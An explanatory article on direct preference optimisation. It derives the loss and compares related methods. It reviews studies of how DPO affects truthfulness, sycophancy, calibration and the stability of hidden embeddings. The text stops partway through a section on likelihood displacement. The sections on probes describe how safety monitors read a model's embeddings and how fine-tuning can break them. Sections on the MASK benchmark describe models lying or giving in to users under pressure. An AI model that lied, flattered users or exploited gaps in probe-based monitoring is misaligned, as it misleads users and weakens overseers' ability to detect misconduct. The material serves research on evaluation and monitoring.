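# Direct preference optimisation: its effects on honesty and embedding stability in chat models

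## How DPO works, and what honesty and embedding stability mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". DPO raises the likelihood of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measuring the change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict human preferences, then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

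DPO raises two concerns. The first is that it could make a model less honest, because it trains on labels that record which of two answers a person or another model chose, and the chosen answer is not always the true one. The second is that training changes the vectors a model computes internally, called hidden embeddings. Safety researchers have built monitoring tools that read these vectors, and the tools would fail if DPO changed them too much. Both concerns are hard to test on a finished chat model, because DPO is only one of several training stages and any of them may have caused the result.

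### DPO's place in the training of a chat model

Chat models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to do so by training it to imitate given answers, with no rejected answers for contrast. Preference training comes next, often with DPO. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts.

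*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual methods of post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. Their order varies. For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the same order. The developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, ran reinforcement learning before DPO.

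Some developers leave DPO out. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, training for reasoning and agent work with checkable outcomes often skips preference tuning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning starts directly from the SFT checkpoints. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage for open-ended quality, but that stage uses reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the model learns from its own answers rather than from a fixed set of pairs. Findings about DPO are therefore relevant to many open models, but not to every chat model.

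Researchers can measure DPO's own contribution by comparing checkpoints saved before and after it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and scored the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and a negative score means that the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2 7B scored −0.12 as a base model, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after the last reinforcement-learning stage. Someone who compared only the base and final models could have blamed preference training for this drop, which came almost entirely with SFT. Other drops did come at the DPO stage. For example, OLMo 3 Instruct's score on short chat messages fell from −0.09 to −0.30. Even a drop like that could come from either the DPO loss or the preference pairs, and researchers have to hold one fixed and vary the other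 to separate their effects.

### From preferences to a loss

Given prompt x, the model in training gives answer y the probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it the probability π₀(y|x). Both are products of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, which makes them tiny, so in practice people work with their logarithms.

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between the two rewards:

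P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An answer whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of three units raises that to 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward without straying far from the reference model:

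maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Beta (β) sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and because without a restraint the chat model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

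This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns it into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm. The whole expression then becomes the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution πᵣ, minus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is πᵣ itself:

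πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If one answer's reward is half a point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 148 when β = 0.1, and about 2.7 when β = 0.5. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum exactly for real text, so the formula is hard to use directly.

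Rafailov and colleagues used it in reverse. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log[ πᵣ(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The term β · log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward: a model and its reference model together define a reward for every answer, without any separate reward model. The awkward Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it adds the same amount to the rewards of both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores it. What remains is an ordinary classification problem. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises

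L = −E[ log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ) ]

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the frozen copy. The model generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, for any reward function, some model expresses an equivalent one through the change of variables, meaning one that predicts the same preferences and has the same optimal model. The theorem does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs will produce that model.

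The source of the answer pairs also matters, although the formula does not show this. In textbook DPO, the reference model writes both answers and people compare them. In practice, developers reuse public datasets of answers written by other models. When no SFT model from the same source was available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used it as the reference, to narrow the mismatch between the reference and the model that wrote the answers.

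### What the gradient does

Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β · E[ σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ) · ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ) ]

Training steps go against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign. Inside the last bracket, ∇log π(y⁺|x) is the direction that moves the model's parameters towards making the chosen answer more likely, and the subtracted term pushes away from the rejected answer. The β in front scales the whole step, and the σ factor gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. When training starts, the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. The weight rises towards 1 for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and falls towards 0 for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin, which then contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this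 weighting could make a model's text degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the difference is 10, the input to σ is 1, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. If the log-probability of the chosen answer instead falls by 10 and that of the rejected answer falls by 20, the difference and the loss are the same, even though the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely than before. Rafailov and colleagues describe the update as raising the chosen answer and lowering the rejected one. That is a fair description of each term separately, but both terms act on the same weights, and the loss depends only on their combined effect. When the chosen answer loses probability to other answers, researchers call it likelihood displacement.

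Truth appears nowhere in the formula either. An accurate answer and a flattering one get the same treatment if they carry the same mark.

Beta indirectly controls how strongly DPO ties the model to its reference. For the model to give the chosen answer a 90 per cent chance of winning, β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios must reach 2.2. That requires a difference of 22 with β = 0.1, but only 4.4 with β = 0.5. With a large beta, the loss is therefore low after a small departure from the reference, and the gradient shrinks sooner. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, re-ran the released OLMo 2 recipe, which uses a beta of 5 with a length-normalised loss that divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a beta of 5 on the average log-probability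 equals 0.025 on the total, so betas from different recipes can't be compared directly.

The original experiments covered film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the best setting of RLHF's usual algorithm. These scores measure how well a model satisfies a judge, and none of the experiments measured honesty.

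### The methods usually compared with DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in RLHF, needs prompts and a source of reward, normally a reward model trained on preference pairs. It is an online method, which means it trains on answers the model generates during training, and it keeps a reference model for the KL penalty. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO also trains a critic to estimate the expected reward, and clips each update to keep it small.

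*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is also online and needs prompts with either a reward model or an automatic checker. It drops the critic and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard form keeps a reference model, but Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their version and call that common practice.

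Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers labelled good or bad, so it does not need pairs. It works offline, from a fixed dataset, and uses a reference model.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains offline on preference pairs. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a term that raises the odds of that answer relative to those of the rejected one. ORPO needs no reference model.

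Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also uses preference pairs offline. It drops the reference model and instead trains the chat model to give the chosen answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected answer, by a set margin.

DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are contrastive objectives because their losses combine a positive signal with a negative one. SFT has only the positive signal. Whether a method is online also matters, because it determines whose text the model learns from. *What Broke & Why* describes reinforcement learning as reshaping attempts that the model already makes, and as unable to reinforce one that it never makes. An offline method raises and lowers the probability of text that other models may have written, including text that the trained model would almost never produce.

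### Honesty, truthfulness, sycophancy and calibration

Honesty here means that a model says what it represents as true and admits when it does not know. This differs from truthfulness, which means saying what is in fact true, because a model that represents something false as true can state it honestly.

Suppose a user asks a chat model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. If the model internally represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If it answers "Canberra" because its training favoured that string in quiz questions, but treats Sydney as the capital in everything else it does, the answer is truthful but not honest. If the model represents Canberra as the capital and answers "Canberra", then apologises and agrees when the user objects that it is surely Sydney, it shows sycophantic agreement, which means giving up a correct answer because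 the user disagrees. A model might also answer "Canberra, about 80 per cent sure". It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. This cannot be judged from a single reply.

Sycophantic agreement is normally dishonest as well as untruthful, but not by definition. If the user's objection changed what the model represents as true, the second answer is an honest mistake. Only evidence about the model's inner state or its answers elsewhere can distinguish such a mistake from dishonesty.

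Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned the distinction into a test in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, with the intent that the receiver accept S as true. To find B, they ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and check that the replies agree. To find S, they put the model under pressure, for instance by asking it to write publicity for someone the fact embarrasses. They measure honesty by comparing S with B, and what they call accuracy by comparing B with the facts. They exclude pressure prompts that include claims of new evidence, because these might change the belief itself.

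Across 27 models available in early 2025, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A model that does better on a factual test after DPO may therefore have gained knowledge, or become readier to use it, without becoming more honest. However, the benchmark's honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, and an evasive reply does not count as a lie, so a model that evaded every question would score perfectly.

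### Reading hidden embeddings

We can find out what a model represents either by asking it neutral questions or by examining its internal computation. A language model passes its prompt through several dozen layers, and at each layer it computes a vector for every position in the text. This vector is called the hidden embedding, and in Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers. The vector at each position can use information from earlier positions, and the model produces the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. The middle layers can therefore contain information about a statement that never reaches the answer.

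A linear probe tests whether the embeddings encode a given distinction, such as that between true and false statements. The researcher records the embedding h at one layer for a few hundred labelled examples, then fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it.

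Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (some papers write AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements higher. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it is not affected by the choice of cut-off between "true" and "false".

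A successful probe proves that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock found that probes could decode the truth of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" with accuracy at or near the maximum in every model tested, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. A probe may also have found something shallow. On the authorship task, classifiers that saw only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better.

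Researchers compare the directions of two vectors using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ignores length and is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.8 indicates a strong similarity in a space with that many dimensions, even though the vectors are about 37 degrees apart.

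### Three senses of embedding stability

Embedding stability is the extent to which hidden embeddings, and what can be read from them, stay the same after fine-tuning. The term covers three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Closeness means that the vectors stay near their old positions. To measure it, a researcher feeds the same text to the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the embeddings at the same layer and position, often by cosine similarity. Readability means that a new probe, trained on the new embeddings, recovers the information as well as the old probe did from the old ones. Probe transfer, the strictest practical test, requires the old probe to work unchanged on the new model. Someone who monitors a model through probes needs this when the model is updated.

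Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two descendants of each: a chat model and a model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the descendants, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. This is partly because a probe's score depends only on an embedding's component along the probe's weight vector w, so embeddings can change greatly at right angles to w without affecting the score. None of these descendants isolates the effect of DPO, and the probes detected harmfulness rather than honesty, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports similarly small losses for truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B.

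Embeddings can also stay readable when probes fail to transfer. In one experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 steps of further training, but a corrective map between the old and new embeddings restored it. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. In a worse case from the same paper, a training objective removed the information altogether, so freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, even though the model predicted text as well as before. An old probe can stop working in either case, so distinguishing them requires training a new one.

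A good transferred AUROC does not guarantee that an alarm with a fixed cut-off will still work. If fine-tuning shifts every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC do not change, but the alarm can start to fire constantly or never.

None of this can be judged from how far the weights moved. Shiromani measured released checkpoints and found that DPO stages moved the weights by 0.0001 to 0.001 of their overall size, compared with roughly 0.15 for SFT. But the DPO steps changed the model's next-token predictions 400 to 23,000 times as much as random steps of the same length would, compared with about 5 times for SFT. These are rates per unit of movement, and SFT moves the weights more than a hundred times further, so they do not show that DPO changes a model more in total. They do show that a DPO model won't necessarily behave like its predecessor just because its weights are nearly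 the same.

Comparisons of embeddings also have to hold the prompt fixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after an instruction to judge their correctness. Within the same model, the two probes' directions were very different in the early and middle layers, and almost perpendicular there for simple factual recall. If a study gives the base model plain text and the DPO model a chat template, an effect of the template can look like an effect of training.

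## What honesty and truthfulness tests show for DPO and other methods

Researchers who tested language models before and after DPO have reported mixed results, including lower truthfulness, higher factual accuracy and almost no change. Their tests compare a model's answers with the facts or a reference answer. They do not check whether the answers match what the model itself represents as true, so the results are better evidence about truthfulness than about honesty.

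### A loss of truthfulness that came mostly with SFT

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured truthfulness after SFT, PPO and DPO on the same preference data. They used Pythia, a family of open research models from 2023, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are now outdated, but few studies have tracked truthfulness through each stage so directly. They trained the models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, a general-purpose collection of conversations with a chosen and a rejected reply. The pairs were not selected to reward truthfulness.

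The benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 handwritten questions in 38 categories, aimed at popular misconceptions. One question is whether more people are alive today or have died in the past. Li and colleagues listed about five possible answers to each question and counted how often the model picked the right one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
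|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.4 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 36.8 | 37.9 |
| DPO | 2.9 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 34.1 | 30.5 |
| SFT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 13.8 | 25.6 |
| PPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 24.2 |

The DPO models lost the least, but they may have started from the base model, since the preprint treats the three methods as alternatives. The result therefore does not show that DPO repaired damage from SFT. The SFT and PPO models had a narrower range of likely outputs than the base model, but the DPO models did not, which is consistent with their having started from the base model.

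The version published at ICLR removes this ambiguity. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) first ran SFT on the chosen replies from about 100,000 pairs, then ran PPO and DPO separately from the same SFT checkpoint. They tested three Pythia models and Meta's early Llama 7B model. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25 per cent on average across the four models and both methods. This appears to be a relative change, so a model that started at 40 per cent would end near 30. Most of the fall came during SFT, before DPO began, so DPO can't have caused that part.

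Some of the fall may have occurred because the models stopped repeating one of the listed answers, as the task required. Guessing among five answers would score about 20 per cent, yet after SFT the two smallest models scored zero and the 2.8B model scored 13.8. A model that gets all 817 questions wrong is probably not choosing from the list. SFT on free-flowing conversation could easily teach a model to chat about the question instead. Li and colleagues checked that the base models repeated one of the options in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, but this check did not cover the fine-tuned models.

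They also looked for a cause in the data using influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if one training example had more weight. For the SFT stage of Pythia 6.9B, a small number of examples accounted for most of the estimated effect on truthfulness. In one pair they identified as likely harmful, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States. One reply asks whether the user would prefer a type of candy, and the other claims that the sales data is not public. Neither names a candy, so a model learns nothing true from the pair, whichever reply is marked "chosen".

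### Higher factuality scores after DPO

The main evidence that DPO improves factual accuracy comes from Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained separate copies of an SFT version of LLaMA 7B with DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO, using the same mixture of general instructions and safety-related examples for each. Llama 3.1 70B then compared each reply with a reference answer. The factuality score is the percentage of replies that it rated at least as good as the reference.

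They tested the models on AlpacaFarm prompts, which resemble the training data, and on two sets that resemble it less, AlpacaEval and the harder Sequential Instructions. They also tested a method that involves no further training of the chat model, in which the SFT model wrote 16 replies to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. The last column of the table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval replies that the judge rated at least as concise as the reference.

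| Method | Factuality, AlpacaFarm | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, Sequential Instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 48.7 |
| SFT, best of 16 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 82.9 | 33.5 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 | 56.1 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 | 44.1 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 25.6 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 | 31.9 |

Every method started from the SFT model, so the SFT row is the baseline. DPO raised factuality by 2.5 points on familiar prompts, 5.7 on AlpacaEval and 9.2 on Sequential Instructions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were up to 6.8 points wide, so the smallest gain could be noise, but the largest probably is not. KTO did slightly better than DPO on all three sets, and PPO improved only on the familiar prompts.

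DPO could have produced the gain without adding knowledge. Picking the best of 16 replies raised the SFT model's score on Sequential Instructions by 7.1 points without changing its weights, so the model could already produce those better answers. DPO may mostly have made it produce them more often, which is still an improvement for users.

A bigger problem is that Janiak and colleagues define factuality as accuracy and completeness together, which favours longer answers. In one of their examples, the instruction is to estimate how long it takes to paint a room. The reference answer is "Approximately 8 hours", and the SFT model's reply gives 8 to 12 hours, depending on the level of detail and the painter's skill. The judge rated the reply better on factuality and worse on conciseness. On AlpacaEval, the six methods in the table rank in almost the reverse order for factuality as for conciseness,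 with only DPO and KTO out of place. Six methods are too few to prove that length drives the scores, but the pattern suggests it contributes.

DPO showed no advantage in a test that depends less on completeness. Janiak and colleagues had an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it summarise Reddit posts, then used a separate classifier to detect claims that the posts did not support. This directly measures one kind of hallucination. At a low sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, 83.0 per cent of the SFT model's summaries and 82.8 per cent of the DPO model's counted as factual. At a higher temperature, an error table in their 2025 preprint implies 80.7 per cent for SFT and 81.2 per cent for DPO. PPO, ORPO and KTO all fell within half a point of these figures.

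The judge is also imperfect. Its factuality ratings matched those of human annotators 77.6 per cent of the time, in a test on replies from four stronger models rather than the LLaMA 7B models in the experiment. Ratings from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the first judge's about 73 per cent of the time for the DPO model and 71 per cent for the SFT model.

Janiak and colleagues repeated some of their LLaMA experiments with Qwen2. With LLaMA, SFT's factuality had held up worst on unfamiliar prompts. With Qwen2, the SFT model scored 13 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts, while the DPO model scored 7 points lower. These differences between test sets don't show which Qwen2 model was more accurate overall, but they suggest that SFT does not always do poorly on unfamiliar prompts.

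### DPO from three different starting points

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO, KTO and two other contrastive objectives, IPO and CPO, on 13 benchmarks. They kept the preference data fixed, using UltraFeedback, a set of about 63,000 pairs, and varied the starting model among three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the base model after SFT on UltraChat's AI-written conversations, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned release.

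The TruthfulQA score is MC2, which is the share of the model's total probability across the listed answers that falls on true answers. The SFT column in the table shows the result of training the same original model on UltraChat.

| Where preference training started | SFT only | DPO | KTO | IPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after SFT | 43.7 | 44.8 | 45.9 | 41.4 | 45.1 |
| Base model, no SFT | 43.7 | 51.2 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
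| Instruction-tuned release | 49.5 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 63.9 |

Only the first row compares a model before and after DPO, which added 1.1 points. The other two rows compare SFT and DPO applied separately to the same starting model, using different data. The last row shows an 18.7-point gap in favour of DPO, but Saeidi and colleagues do not list a score for the instruction-tuned release before further training, so DPO may have raised the score or SFT on UltraChat may have lowered it. The models trained with the four contrastive objectives all scored between 63.9 and 68.2, as we would expect if the release already scored in the sixties and preference training changed little. In that case, most of the gap would come from SFT lowering the score.

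The base model trained directly with DPO, without SFT, scored 7.5 points higher than the SFT model on TruthfulQA but lower on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations. A developer who chose between the two on TruthfulQA alone would therefore pick the worse chat model.

### TruthfulQA as a test of honesty

TruthfulQA compares a model's answers with the facts and does not measure what the model believes. A model that has learned to give sceptical-sounding answers can correctly answer a question about a popular myth even if it internally represents the myth as true.

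TruthfulQA's questions also give the model no particular reason to lie, so a score is closest to what Ren and colleagues call accuracy. In their tests, accuracy rose with training compute while honesty fell, so a higher score after DPO is weak evidence of greater honesty.

A higher TruthfulQA score may not even be good evidence of greater knowledge. In the experiments by Saeidi and colleagues, the SFT and DPO versions of the instruction-tuned Mistral were almost 19 points apart on TruthfulQA but nearly equal on two other tests. They scored 61.0 and 61.6 respectively on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 7.47 and 7.51 out of 10 on MT-Bench. If DPO had given the model much better knowledge than SFT did, their MMLU scores should have differed more. It is more likely that the two kinds of training changed how readily the model favours answers that sound like common myths.

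The scoring method also affects the results. Li and colleagues had the model write out its choice, so a reply in the wrong format counted as false. MC2 requires no written reply, so formatting errors cannot affect the score. However, a model can earn an MC2 score of 60 on a question even if its most probable answer is false, because several true answers can share the remaining probability. The same training run could therefore lower one score and raise the other.

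### Training settings and resistance to false statements

During DPO, developers often measure how strongly the model prefers chosen answers to rejected ones, and use this preference score to select a checkpoint. *Capability Traps in DPO*, an ICML 2026 paper, examines whether ability rises with the score in three open models. In one, logic ability fell sharply as the score rose. Pollanen's preprint *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) describes experiments so similar that it is probably an earlier version of the same work, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

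Pollanen trained Mistral 7B, LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B for 200 steps at each of 13 values of beta, from 0.0005 to 0.1. The 14 short test items covered logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. For each item, Pollanen subtracted the average log-probability per token of a wrong answer from that of a correct one. A positive difference means the model favoured the correct answer.

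In LLaMA 2, the correlation between the preference score and the logic score across the 13 settings was −0.91. In Mistral it was +0.27, so the effect is not general. The logic score rests on only three items, and Pollanen describes LLaMA 2's logic results as flat across the sweep, so the strong correlation reflects changes that were consistent but small. Even so, a rising preference score does not guarantee that a model is getting better at anything except separating chosen answers from rejected ones.

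The result for resistance to false statements is much less clear. It rests on two items, one about a flat Earth and one about incorrect arithmetic. Mistral favoured the correct answers at 10 of the 13 values of beta, with no steady trend. The two items tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.50, so averaging them hides much of the variation in each.

Results also varied widely between repeated runs. At a beta of 0.01, Mistral's main run scored +1.25 for resistance to false claims, but a separate experiment at the same setting averaged −0.75 over five random seeds. The two results support opposite conclusions about whether the model resisted false claims.

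That second experiment tested whether the order of training matters. One group of models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Resistance to false claims was lower in the second group, at −1.71, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), whereas logic and formatting fell significantly. Pollanen attributes the loss to the earlier exposure to a higher beta, but the second group also trained for twice as long, so the extra steps could have caused it. The details are also unsettled, because the summary of *Capability Traps in DPO* reports lasting damage to mathematics and formatting rather than to logic and formatting.

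Pollanen describes a higher beta as stronger training pressure, whereas a higher beta is usually understood to keep the model closer to its reference model. This difference in description does not affect the measurements, but it means that "aggressive training" in the ICML summary does not refer to a low beta.

### Calibration and saying "I don't know"

A model can become more accurate while becoming less likely to answer "I don't know". Suppose an SFT model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, 20 incorrectly and the other 30 with "I don't know", and that after DPO it answers 60 correctly, 38 incorrectly and 2 with "I don't know". Its accuracy has risen by 10 points, but it gives almost twice as many false answers. If it has no better grounds for the extra answers than before, it has also become less honest.

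The benchmarks above would miss this change or even score it as an improvement. In the multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues, a model that says "I don't know" instead of repeating an option gets the question wrong. In the test by Janiak and colleagues, the judge compares each reply with a reference answer, so an admission of ignorance would usually lose. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless requests, which made up 1.4 per cent of the SFT model's replies on AlpacaEval and 2.2 per cent of the DPO model's. But these were refusals on safety grounds, which a model can give even when it is sure of the answer.

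Two of the studies contain indirect evidence about confidence. Li and colleagues measured the average perplexity of the models' own output. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a lower value means more predictable output.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.15 | 6.25 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.40 | 6.43 |
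| Pythia 6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 6.02 | 5.92 |
| Llama 7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.94 | 5.72 |

Both SFT and DPO made output more predictable, and SFT had the larger effect in three of the four models. However, the prompts were designed to provoke toxic text, and a model's phrasing can become more predictable without any increase in its confidence that the statement is true.

Janiak and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 did not reduce factuality overall. They suggest that preference training had made the models overconfident, leaving so little probability on alternative answers that the extra randomness had little effect. That may be so, but a well-calibrated model that put high probability on correct answers would produce the same result. The SFT model's factuality also changed little, falling by at most 2.1 points on the three instruction sets, so the result is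 not specific to preference-trained models.

A proper calibration test compares a model's confidence in its answers with how often answers given at that level of confidence are correct. To isolate DPO's effect, a researcher would have to test an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it on the same questions, counting correct answers, false answers and admissions of ignorance separately.

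### Why the studies disagree

The three studies that trained on large preference datasets all used a beta of 0.1 for DPO but differed in almost everything else, so beta does not explain their different results.

| Study | Model before DPO | Preference data | DPO learning rate and duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pythia and Llama 7B after SFT | HH | 0.00000002 for the two largest models, 3 epochs | TruthfulQA accuracy below the base model, mostly because of SFT |
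| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.0000005, 1 epoch | TruthfulQA MC2 from 43.7 to 44.8 |
| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA 7B after SFT | AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.000001, 5 epochs | Judged factuality on AlpacaEval from 60.5 to 66.2 |

The starting model seems to matter more than the choice of contrastive objective. After DPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs, the three versions of Mistral scored 44.8, 51.2 and 68.2 on TruthfulQA, a range of 23 points. Within each version, scores from the four objectives differed by at most 4.5 points. Score differences between DPO models with different starting points can therefore reflect the starting points more than DPO.

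This also makes the first two studies easier to reconcile. Li and colleagues found that most of the loss in TruthfulQA score came with SFT, and the results of Saeidi and colleagues fit the same pattern if SFT on UltraChat lowered the instruction-tuned model's score. In both cases, SFT, which trained the model to imitate conversations, would have affected the score more than the DPO stage after it.

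Training strength could explain part of the remaining difference, because a weakly trained DPO model has less opportunity to improve or deteriorate. Janiak and colleagues, who found the larger change, used a DPO learning rate (which sets the size of each update to the weights) 50 times as high as Li and colleagues did for models of about the same size. They also trained for more epochs, or passes through the data. Batch sizes differed too, so the ratio of learning rates is only a rough guide to the difference in training strength.

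The effect of the preference data is the hardest to separate from that of the other factors. Some HH pairs, like the one about candy, contain no informative reply. Other datasets may have more accurate chosen answers, in which case the same DPO loss would push the model towards better information. But none of these three studies compared DPO on two preference datasets with the same starting model and other settings fixed. All three also used general-purpose or safety-related pairs, so their results do not show what DPO would do with pairs selected to reward honesty.

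## How DPO can make the chosen answer less likely

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability during preference training. It can affect a model's honesty because the lost probability goes to other answers, which may be false. Training on a dataset in which every chosen answer is accurate therefore may not make the model more accurate.

### A falling loss and a falling chosen answer

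Suppose that β = 0.1 and that training changes the log-probabilities of one preference pair as follows.

| Answer | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −20 | −25 | −5 |
| Rejected | −21 | −40 | −19 |

The difference between the two changes is −5 − (−19) = 14, and multiplying by β gives a margin of 1.4. The loss falls from 0.693 to −log σ(1.4) = 0.220, so the run looks successful even though the chosen answer has become e⁵, or about 148, times less likely.

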